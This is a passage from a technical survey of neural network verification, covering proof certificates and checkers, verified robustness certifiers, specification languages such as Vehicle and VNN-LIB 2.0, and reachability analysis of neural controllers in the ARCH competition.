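Imarabou's exact checking took 106 seconds on average for 90 proofs about a robot navigation network, about 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker's 0.05 seconds. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures that they chose to make the theorems easier to prove, and they expect other structures to be faster.

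### Smaller proofs

Proofs can also be too large to store. Marabou records lemmas as it searches, before it can determine which ones are necessary for the final proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes the unnecessary ones in two steps.

The search starts at each leaf and traces first the lemmas its weighted sum uses, then the earlier lemmas those depend on. Marabou can delete any lemma the search never reaches.

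They then look for lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the active case above, the largest value is −0.1 with the lemma that f₂ is at most 0. Without the lemma, f₂ could be as large as 1 and the largest value would be 0.9, so the proof needs the lemma. But if the query had asked whether d can be at least 1.5, the largest value would be −1.5 with the lemma and −0.5 without it. Both are negative, so the proof would not need the lemma.

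The table shows the average results when the method drops the lemmas with the smallest effect first.

| Benchmark | Lists of weights per proof | Checking time (seconds) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 → 7.8 | +11% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 14 → 2.6 | +7% |
| CORA (MNIST digits) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | +24% |
| MaxLeaky (other activation functions) | 55,343 → 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −2% |
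| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +5% |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 0.96 | +2% |

Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more queries. With 16 GB of memory, the original version answered 123 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting unreachable lemmas eliminated the memory failures, and Marabou then answered 151 queries and timed out on the other 29. The second step made the proofs even smaller, but the number of answers fell to 148.

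### A standard proof format

Imarabou can check only proofs from Marabou. PICID, the version of Marabou with clause learning, instead writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an independent program, can check them with exact arithmetic. Carcara has no formal correctness proof, but the proof assistant Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs.

Each step of an Alethe proof contains a fact, the rule used to derive it and the earlier facts it depends on. For the example network, one leaf would prove that the first ReLU is not active, and the other that it is not inactive. A final step would combine the two into a contradiction.

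Alethe also requires weights for the variable limits, which Marabou's lists leave out. PICID calculates them from the coefficients in the weighted sum. In the active case, the result is

(f₂ − d − a₁) + (0 − f₂) + (d − 0.1) + (a₁ − 0) = −0.1.

The first bracket equals 0 and the others are at least 0, so their sum cannot be negative.

Before PICID writes a list of weights, it checks that the weighted sum gives a contradiction. If the check fails, for instance because of rounding, PICID marks that step as unproved (a "hole"). Isac and colleagues report that more than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid.

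Most of the problems occurred on Cersyve, a set of 20 queries about control systems. Running on 16 cores, PICID returned "proved" for ten of them. Carcara accepted six of the proofs in full, found holes in two and rejected two. For one query, PICID returned "proved" although Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in that proof marked the parts of the search where the mistake could be, and without the proof a user would have had no warning.

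Producing and checking proofs takes extra time. Writing proofs in Alethe increased Marabou's average running time on true properties by 18% to 60%, depending on the benchmark. On ACAS Xu, PICID with 16 cores took about 10 minutes on average to prove a property, and Carcara took about 17 minutes to check the proof.

NeuralSAT is much faster than PICID and verified 135 ACAS Xu properties, compared with PICID's 110. But NeuralSAT's own checker confirmed proofs for only 58 of its properties, while Carcara confirmed proofs for 98 of PICID's. For the other 77, NeuralSAT produced no proof in 55 cases, and checking ran out of time or memory in 22. NeuralSAT's checker also relies on repeated calls to an optimisation solver that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding errors remain possible.

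### Proofs that use abstraction

PICID is slower than the leading verifiers partly because it does without their fast approximate methods, which Isac and colleagues call intrinsically complex to prove. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a way to bring one form of abstraction into such proofs. They replace the network with a smaller, abstract network whose possible outputs include all of the original's. The proof then has two parts:

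1. For every allowed input, the abstract network's set of possible outputs contains the original network's output.
2. No output in these sets breaks the property.

Marabou can already produce the second part. For the first, Elboher and colleagues write proof rules for the verifier CORA's method of merging neurons with similar ranges. In their example, two hidden neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. The next layer multiplies them by 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The abstract network replaces all three with an unknown number from this range. To check the step, a program only has to confirm that the remaining weights are unchanged and recalculate the range.

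Removing both ReLUs from the example network would leave d = x + p, where p is between −1 and 1. A single weighted sum, without any splits, could then prove that d is below 2.5, but not that it is below 0.1, because x + p can be as large as 2. For the second bound, the verifier would have to put neurons back and try again.

Elboher and colleagues expected smaller networks to produce shorter proofs but had not yet implemented or tested the method. They also mentioned a separate project that proves abstract-interpretation verifiers sound by having developers define them in a special-purpose language.

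### Proving the verifier correct

Developers can prove once that a verification program never certifies a false property, instead of checking every verdict. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for a robustness certifier they wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

They had found serious faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. Both programs use the Lipschitz test that Murray's later method extends to rounded arithmetic, so each is sound only if its Lipschitz constants are not too small.

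To expose one bug, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST classifier and doubled those in the next. This did not change the network's function, but it made the older program calculate constants that were far too small. The program certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of those certified images.

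A second bug made the program certify any input whose scores were all equal, at any distance. A third, caused by rounding, meant that for networks with very small weights the program could calculate a constant of 0, which would mean that the output never changes.

The older program's method was also unsound in principle. Its Lipschitz calculation depended on the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The program estimated this maximum by applying the matrix repeatedly to a random vector and measuring the stretch. A certifier needs an estimate that is never too low, but this one can never exceed the true maximum and may fall below it.

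Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's maximum stretch from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its maximum stretch, so it gives an upper bound. Multiplying a matrix M by its transpose gives MᵀM, whose maximum stretch is the square of M's. The program repeats this multiplication on each result, computes the upper bound for the last one and takes square roots to undo the squaring. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose maximum stretch is 1, the bound is 1.41 at the start, 1.19 after one round, 1.09 after two and 1.04 after three.

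Soundness reduced precision very little. On a classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older program. Attacks on the network showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. Certifying one output took about 8 milliseconds, but calculating the constants with exact fractions took 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network and hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray later did the same calculation orders of magnitude faster by using 64-bit numbers and tracking the rounding error.

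The verified certifier is incomplete, and it handles only one kind of property and only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Rocq-NN-Roll, a 2026 verifier proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq, handles other kinds of properties, but Isac and colleagues say it works only on networks with a few neurons.

### What users still have to trust

Each design reduces the amount of software that users have to trust, but none reduces it to zero.

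| Design | What must be correct | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou with its C++ checker | The checker and its floating-point arithmetic | Translation of the network and property into equations |
| Marabou with Imarabou | Imandra, and the parts of the checker without a proof | The same translation |
| PICID with Carcara | Carcara | The same translation, and simplifications made before the search |
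| Tobler and colleagues' certifier | Dafny, and some mathematical facts assumed without proof | Export of the weights, and rounding in the running network |

The translation matters because the proof checker receives only equations and limits, not the network file, and confirms that they have no solution. If the program that reads the file swaps two weights, the checker can accept a valid proof about a different network. PICID also simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, and sometimes simplification alone settles the query. This happened for 46 of the SafeNLP properties it proved, so there was no proof to check for them.

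With a proof assistant, users do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. Murray used the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs for the later certifier that allows for rounding. Rocq checks every step, so Murray concentrated on auditing the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements, where a mistake could make a valid proof useless.

Murray also showed how an attacker could exploit the assumption that a network runs in exact arithmetic. The attack adds a million to the output of every neuron in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusts the output layer to cancel this. In exact arithmetic, the change hardly affects the scores, and it leaves the Lipschitz constants the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the scores lose much of their detail when the network runs. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images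 correctly, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Using the same attack on a CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

No checker can determine whether the specification is the one the user meant. If someone types d ≥ 1 instead of d ≥ 0.1 in the query for the example network, every tool in the table that accepts such queries could produce or accept a correct proof, but it would show only that d is below 1.

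## Properties of programs that contain a network

A verifier can only check a property that someone has written down, usually as a formula in linear real arithmetic. Such a formula combines weighted sums of variables, comparisons such as ≤, and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* bases its specification language on this logic, which is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a formula holds. But people who rely on a network usually care about a different kind of property, such as "the car brakes when there is a stop sign". This property refers to a car and a sign, while the network in the car receives only a list of numbers.

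### Three classes of properties

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that researchers verify into three classes. One class, geometric properties, depends on distances between inputs, not on what the inputs mean. This class includes robustness and local equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar answers near a given input. An engineer might check local equivalence after quantising a network.

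Hyperproperties apply to all inputs, not just those near known data, and they typically compare two runs of a network. Fairness is an example. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define it for a sensitive feature i, such as sex, as follows:

if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, then f(x) = f(x′).

The network that predicted students' maths scores broke this rule by up to 22 points. Monotonicity, which also compares two runs, requires that raising one input never lowers the output. SoftSign loses this property in 32-bit arithmetic.

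Global robustness requires a classifier to assign the same class to any two inputs that are close together. A classifier of real-valued inputs can meet this requirement literally only if it assigns the same class to every input, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker version, confidence-based robustness, which allows different classes near the boundary.

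Domain-specific properties use the meaning of the inputs, as the ACAS Xu rules do. Engineers usually write them, but *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes SpecTRA, a program that derives them from recorded observations. SpecTRA produced 30 rules for networks that choose the quality of streamed video and one rule for networks that control congestion on the internet. α,β-CROWN then checked the rules on trained networks, with ten minutes for each, and found counterexamples to some. A counterexample to a generated rule is hard to interpret, because the network may be behaving badly or the rule may be a wrong generalisation from the observations.

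### Why a stop sign has no formula

Suppose a network f receives a camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and it must decelerate whenever a stop sign is ahead. The postcondition is easy to write, since it only requires the output to be "decelerate". The precondition must identify every image with a stop sign ahead using only pixel values.

A stop sign at one position, in fixed light, corresponds to a particular pattern of pixel values. If the sign moves slightly to the left, different pixels turn red. A formula that defines stop signs by their pixel values would need to cover every position, size and angle, as well as signs that are faded, snowy or half hidden by a branch. Xie and colleagues point out that if anyone could write such a formula, a car could use it to detect stop signs without machine learning.

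Robustness proofs cover only small regions around labelled photographs, so a photograph of a new stop sign on a new street will almost certainly fall outside them.

### A second network as the precondition

Xie and colleagues propose to let another network decide which images show a stop sign. They train this specification network, g, to answer "yes" or "no", and the rule becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

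A solver can handle this formula because g, like f, consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. The solver encodes both networks, gives them the same input, and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". The researchers built a prototype on Marabou without substantially changing the solver.

They tested it on classifiers of handwritten digits and traffic signs. One property was a simplified form of the stop-sign rule: if g recognises an image as a given digit or sign, f must put it in that class. Another compared two networks that should compute the same function. A third required f to classify familiar-looking images with high confidence. The networks were tiny. For the traffic-sign version of the first property, f and g each had three hidden layers, with 12 neurons per layer in f and five in g, and the images were 16 × 16 pixels.

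The experiments consisted of 2,200 verification tasks. The solver proved the first property in all 50 traffic-sign tasks that tested it. One digit task timed out, and all the remaining tasks ended in counterexamples. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties.

### When the specification network is wrong

A specification network g can miss a stop sign, in which case the rule does not require f to brake for it. If g recognises 99% of the images that show a stop sign, a proof of the rule implies that f fails to brake on at most the remaining 1%.

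The proof helps only if g deserves more trust than f, because the 99% figure comes from testing g on labelled images, and testing f on the same images would measure f's failure rate directly. That could be the case if one organisation tested a detector very thoroughly and many manufacturers then proved their own networks against it. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could publish specification networks for this purpose. They also recommend training f and g on different data, and preferably with different architectures, since otherwise both may miss the same signs.

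If g instead outputs "yes" for an image without a stop sign, the rule requires f to brake for no reason. The solver considers every combination of pixel values, including random noise, so it can easily find such images. The resulting counterexample may be due to a mistake in g rather than in f.

The rule is also trivially true if g never outputs "yes". Xie and colleagues believe that their traffic-sign networks satisfied the property because the images had low resolution. But they do not report how accurate the specification networks were, so some of the 50 proofs could hold only for this trivial reason. One way to check would be to run each g on real images of its sign.

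To avoid counterexamples that look like noise, the researchers add an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on digits usually reconstructs digits well and other images badly, so the researchers restrict the property to images that differ from their reconstruction by at most ε. The counterexamples they show with this condition look much more like digits, whereas none of those they looked at without it resembled the digits in the data set. But the autoencoder is also a learned model, and the proof doesn't cover any real digit that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

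### Generated images

Another approach is to describe a scene with a few numbers and use a network to generate the image. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) does this for an aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. A generator network takes the aircraft's state, plus a few extra inputs for other variation in the image, and produces a picture that becomes the controller's input. The combined network has only a few inputs, and its safety property can be stated in terms of the aircraft's position instead of pixels. The paper proves that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

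*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a generator because no established method can mathematically describe the range of real images that a system might encounter. The guarantee therefore covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces images with fog or a truck on the runway, the proof does not cover those cases. The 2021 paper compares generators with a recall metric, which helps to choose a better one but does not show that any generator is complete. It also suggests combining generated images with small pixel changes, which would extend a proof to real images that closely resemble a generated one.

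A specification network can evaluate real photographs, but the solver may use noise that the network misclassifies. Using a generator instead keeps most noise out of the solver's search, but may also exclude real situations.

A designer can also split the car's software so that the rule no longer mentions images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe that safety requirements concern objects and the relations between them. As a research agenda, they recommend that a perception network output an explicit description of the scene, state how uncertain that description is, and report "unknown" when conditions are outside its assumptions. For the stop sign, an ordinary proof could then show that the program brakes whenever the description contains a sign ahead. Engineers would still need to test empirically whether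 the description contains the sign when it should, but they could do so separately.

### A car in a crosswind

A complete proof about the program is possible when the network's inputs are measurements rather than images. In an example from Daggitt and colleagues, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind pushes it sideways. At each time step, the controller reads a sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line, then changes the car's sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

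Let c(x, y) be the controller's output when the current reading is x and the previous one is y. The proof needs one fact about the controller. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The number 1.25 is exactly what the road's width allows. In the model, the new position is the old position plus the velocity plus the wind. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three successive positions, r₀ and r₁ the first two sensor readings, and e₀ and e₁ the errors in them. Substituting the model's equations into each other gives

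p₂ = 2p₁ − p₀ + c(r₁, r₀) + shift,

where "shift" is the latest change in the wind. Each position is the reading minus its error, so

p₂ = [c(r₁, r₀) + 2r₁ − r₀] − 2e₁ + e₀ + shift.

The bracket is less than 1.25 in absolute value, and the other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. These add up to 3, so p₂ is less than 3 metres from the centre and the car is on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, so the same argument applies to the next step. If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, it stays on the road for any number of steps. Daggitt and colleagues carried out this induction in the proof assistant Agda.

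The network itself does not receive metres. The program first converts each reading x to (x + 4)/8, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. The whole argument therefore consists of three lemmas:

1. **The network meets its property.** For inputs z₀ and z₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625, the output plus 16z₀ − 8z₁ lies between 2.75 and 5.25.
2. **The component meets its property.** If a network satisfies lemma 1, the network together with the conversion satisfies the condition on c(x, y) in metres.
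3. **The program meets its property.** If a controller satisfies that condition, the car stays on the road.

Marabou checks lemma 1 by searching for an input that makes the sum at least 5.25, and then for one that makes it at most 2.75.

The formula c(x, y) = y − 2x makes the bracket zero and keeps the car within 1.75 metres of the centre, so this car does not need a neural network. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy and note that a real controller would also have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles. The condition leaves some room for such goals, because the network's output may differ from y − 2x by up to 1.25 in either direction.

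### The embedding gap

Lemma 2 is easy for the car because the conversion is a single linear formula, but in general it is the least well supported of the three lemmas. The program's property is about metres, switches or patients, while the network's property is about vectors without units. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical way to connect the two the embedding gap. Network solvers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code. Proof assistants can, but the user would have to write out and handle the network's property by hand, which for an image may involve tens of thousands of inputs.

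Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the gap with an input that can only be "yes" or "no", which a program might encode as 1 and 0. The exact condition for the solver is

z = 0 or z = 1.

The constraint "z = 0 or z = 1" can force the solver to split the problem, and 20 inputs constrained this way have about a million combinations. Users therefore tend to write 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 instead. The solver then also considers values such as 0.97, which correspond to no possible answer.

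A small network shows what can go wrong. Let

h(z) = ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − ½),

and suppose h should stay below 0.1. For both real answers it does, since h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 − 1 = 0. But h(0.5) = 0.5, so a solver that is allowed any value between 0 and 1 reports a counterexample that can never occur. The looser encoding is thus a relaxation in the specification itself, with the usual effect that proofs stay valid but some true properties become impossible to prove.

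### Two ways to close the gap

Vehicle, the language that Daggitt and colleagues designed, lets users write a specification in metres and include the conversion to the network's inputs. The compiler then eliminates the variables in metres and produces queries about those inputs. For the car, it converts the limit of 3.25 metres to 0.90625. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

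Vehicle can only pass Marabou problems that Marabou can handle, which are searches for one set of values that satisfies linear constraints. If a specification multiplies two variables or alternates "for every" with "there exists", Vehicle's compiler reports an error and shows which part caused it. This is useful because some specifications are more than 300 lines long.

The same specification can guide training. Vehicle translates it into a loss that measures how far the network is from meeting the property. In one translation, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), which is zero when the condition holds. Training with this loss makes the property more likely to hold but does not guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the trained network. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for the solver, but they did not prove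 this for the translation into Agda.

CAISAR, a platform from the same French research organisation as PyRAT, moves part of the specification into the network instead. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes how it reads specifications in WhyML, a language from conventional program verification, and translates them for nine verification tools. If a specification includes a calculation that the tools' input format cannot express, CAISAR adds the calculation to the network as extra operations. It can also join several networks into one and translate support vector machines, an older type of classifier, into a network-like form.

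This is useful for the ACAS Xu rules. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, but verifiers receive a limit of about 3.99 because the network's outputs are on a different scale. With CAISAR, users can write 1,500 and specify the conversion, which becomes part of the network. Alberti and colleagues checked each of the ten rules on one network, with and without the added conversion.

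| Tool | Original networks | With the conversion added |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 correct | 7 correct, 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 correct, 4 timeouts | 2 correct, 8 timeouts |
| Marabou (Python version) | 7 correct, 1 wrong, 2 timeouts | 4 wrong, 6 timeouts |

The conversion is only arithmetic on five inputs and one output, yet it caused serious trouble. CAISAR processes each input separately, whereas verifiers work best on whole vectors, and the added operations exposed faults in two of the tools. Vehicle avoids these problems by leaving the network unchanged and rewriting the query. CAISAR's approach can express more properties, including those in which one network's output is another network's input.

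Tools may be unable to prove such a property even when it can be expressed. Alberti and colleagues tested one about two networks in sequence, with a one-hour limit. PyRAT and nnenum timed out, and the Python version of Marabou reported that the property was false. Every tool timed out when they checked whether two networks' outputs always differ by at most 0.125. PyRAT, run through CAISAR, gave the same answers as a specialised verifier on ten robustness queries for a support vector machine, but took about 450 times as long.

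### VNN-LIB 2.0

Most of these tools depend on VNN-LIB, the standard query language. Version 1.0 had no formal definition, so solvers implemented incompatible variants. A query could refer to only one network, with one input vector and one output vector, and could not specify whether the solver should reason about real numbers or 32-bit numbers.

A fairness or monotonicity query needs two runs of the same network. Under version 1.0, users had to merge two copies into a single larger network first. As Roy and colleagues point out, the merged file is not the one that engineers deploy, and the solver cannot tell that bounds for one copy also apply to the other. In version 2.0, a query can declare a network f and then a second one that is "equal to" f. To look for a violation of monotonicity in the first input, the user then asks for x and x′ with

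x₁ ≤ x′₁, xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, and f(x) > f(x′).

A second network can also be "isomorphic to" the first, meaning it has the same structure but different weights, for example after retraining. Queries can now also refer to values inside a network.

Version 2.0 also makes the implementation gap explicit by requiring a declared number type, such as "float32", for every input and output. A user who writes "real" instead allows the solver to ignore rounding, and accepts that the answer may be wrong for the program that runs. Existing verifiers can therefore keep working with real numbers, but users must choose this explicitly.

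Roy and colleagues formalised VNN-LIB in Agda to make sure that its definition is consistent. ONNX has no formal definition, so they listed the information a query needs about a network file, such as its number types and the function it computes, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. Each version of ONNX can then supply the details.

VNN-LIB 2.0 is still designed for solvers rather than people. Comparisons apply to single numbers, so a robustness query for an image still needs separate limits for each pixel. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example from version 1.0 that takes a couple of thousand lines, although a mathematician could write it in one. VNN-LIB 2.0 also has no dedicated way to describe conversions from metres or from "yes" and "no", so users still need a tool like Vehicle or CAISAR to bridge the embedding gap.

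### Dividing the proof between tools

The car's proof uses Marabou to analyse the network and Agda to reason about the car's behaviour over time. Marabou combines simplex search with numerical bounds, and it can prove a property that depends on thousands of weights with no human-readable meaning. It cannot express statements about a car or an unlimited number of time steps. Agda can prove a statement about any number of steps by induction, but it is poorly suited to analysing a trained network. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network that had been verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons.

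Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, therefore leave the network out of the proof assistant altogether. If ψ is the property required of the network, the proof has two parts:

- ψ(f) holds for the trained network f.
- For every function g, if ψ(g) holds, the program that uses g is safe.

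A solver proves the first part, and a proof assistant proves the second. The second part covers every function with the property, so engineers who retrain the controller only have to run the solver again.

Proof assistants sometimes recheck a proof file several times a minute while someone is working on it, so running Marabou each time would be impractical. Vehicle instead stores Marabou's result with a hash of the network file. If the network file changes, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails.

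The 2026 paper repeats the car proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and uses Rocq for a harder proof about a medical device. Supporting each proof assistant took about 700 to 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle, plus roughly 400 to 1,700 lines in the proof assistant's own language. Only the Agda and Rocq versions connect to Vehicle's stored results, so Isabelle/HOL and Imandra users must confirm some other way that the solver checked the current network. The researchers knew of only one earlier project that had split a proof this way, and it joined the two halves with a pen-and-paper proof.

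The combined proof depends on Vehicle and Marabou being correct, because Agda relies on Vehicle's result that the network meets its property, and Vehicle relies on Marabou's. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace this trust with proof certificates that the proof assistant can check. The car proof also treats the network as a function over the real numbers, and its bounds add up to exactly 3 metres, which leaves no room for rounding error. If rounding could change the controller's output by 0.001, Marabou would have to prove the condition with 1.249 in place of 1.25.

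No tool can prove the assumptions about the wind and the sensor. If a gust shifts the wind by 1.5 instead of 1 in one step, the bound on the car's position rises to 3.5 metres, half a metre beyond the edge of the road.

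## Neural controllers in a loop with a physical system

The proof about the car in the crosswind covers every future time step, but most properties that verifiers check concern a single call to a network. A controller runs repeatedly. Each output changes the physical system, which then supplies the next input, so an error that is harmless in one call can build up over many.

A system described by a single number is enough to show this. Let x be the distance from a target, positive on one side and negative on the other. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. A controller adds a correction u, so that

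next x = 1.2x + u, with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x).

Because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the controller computes −0.5x and the next state is 0.7x. If x starts at 1, it moves to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.343.

A useful proof has to include the physics as well as the network. A verifier could easily prove that the correction is never larger than 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, but a network that computes +0.5x also has this property, and it makes the next state 1.7x. Proving that the controller always pushes towards the target is not enough either. A network that computes −0.15x does this, but the next state is 1.05x, so after 15 steps the distance from the target has more than doubled.

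### Reachability analysis

One method, reachability analysis, follows the system forward in time. It computes a set that contains every state the system can be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the starting set for the next.

Suppose x starts between −1 and 1. Intervals place both ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.7 and 1.7. The true range is −0.7 to 0.7. Zonotopes, which keep track of how u depends on x, place u within 0.25 of −0.5x, so the next state is within 0.25 of 0.7x, and so between −0.95 and 0.95. The table shows the results of converting this range back to an interval and repeating the calculation.

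| Method | Change in width per step | Range after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | × 1.7 | −202 to 202 |
| Zonotopes | × 0.95 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| Exact calculation | × 0.7 | −0.028 to 0.028 |

Intervals would suggest that the controller fails badly, although it works well.

A physical system keeps moving between calls to the controller. For each control period, a reachability tool first encloses the controller's possible outputs, then encloses every solution of the differential equations that describe the motion. Several tools use Taylor models for the second step. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

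### The 2026 ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems compares such tools every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve benchmarks with neural controllers. The organisers do not rank the tools. The table shows the results of three of the tools on eleven of the benchmarks, with a dash where a tool has no listed result.

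| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Cart on a spring (three controllers) | 4 | 5 or 20 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Simple car model | 4 | 10 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Unknown | Proved | Proved |
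| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 0.4 s | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 3 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved | Proved | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | Proved | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | Proved | Proved |
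| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set | Unknown | – |

The "more robust" pendulum controller had to meet a tighter specification than the other one, so its failure does not mean it is worse.

No tool solved the docking or cart-and-pole benchmarks as specified. The cart's controller runs 50 times per second, so a proof about ten seconds of motion covers 500 controller calls. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequency makes the overestimates worse. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range of each state variable to 40% of its width, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume.

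Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its nonlinear specification, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The specification also leaves little margin. At the nearest starting point, the limit is about 0.403 and the fastest allowed starting speed is 0.396, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach could prove the property after its developers halved the range of starting speeds in each direction.

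The navigation robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and its controller was much harder to verify with one training method than with another. One controller learned from individual states and the other from sets of states, which is a form of robust training. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

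The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, comes from the same family of collision-avoidance systems as ACAS Xu. It tests what happens when a pilot follows the advice over time, which the 2017 proofs did not cover. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below. Every second, one of nine networks issues new advice. The specification requires the vertical distance to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

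The pilot may respond to the advice more or less strongly. The analyses with CORA and CROWN-Reach used two fixed rules for choosing the response: always take the middle one, or always take the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Rate of descent at the start (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Broken |
| 25.5 | Broken | Broken |
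| 28.5 | Broken | Broken |

The full specification covers pilots who vary their response from second to second, but the proofs do not. In the failure at 28.5 feet per second, no advice could have met the specification, because even if the pilot immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration in the model, a third of gravity, the distance after two seconds is less than 98 feet. This failure is also not a near collision, since the aircraft are still more than 20 seconds from meeting horizontally.

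The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyzes a different system, which changed the result in one case. The other three tools proved that the single pendulum meets its specification when its controller runs 20 times per second, but immrax found that it fails with continuous control. immrax verified the cruise-control property, two of the three spring-cart properties and the robustly trained navigation controller. For attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's result as "falsified" in a table but as verified in the text.

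Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on the same twelve benchmarks, and the four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same instances. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the networks that verifiers can handle in isolation.

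### From one step to all future time

Reachability analysis normally stops at a fixed time, but in the small example, the zonotope calculation for a single step is enough to bound the state for all time. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.95 and 0.95, which is inside the starting range. The same argument applies to every later step, so the state stays between −1 and 1 forever.

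A certificate function extends this idea to regions of other shapes. It assigns a number to every state, and a condition on how that number changes in one step implies a claim about all future time. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V must be 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and for some fixed κ between 0 and 1 it must satisfy

V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x).

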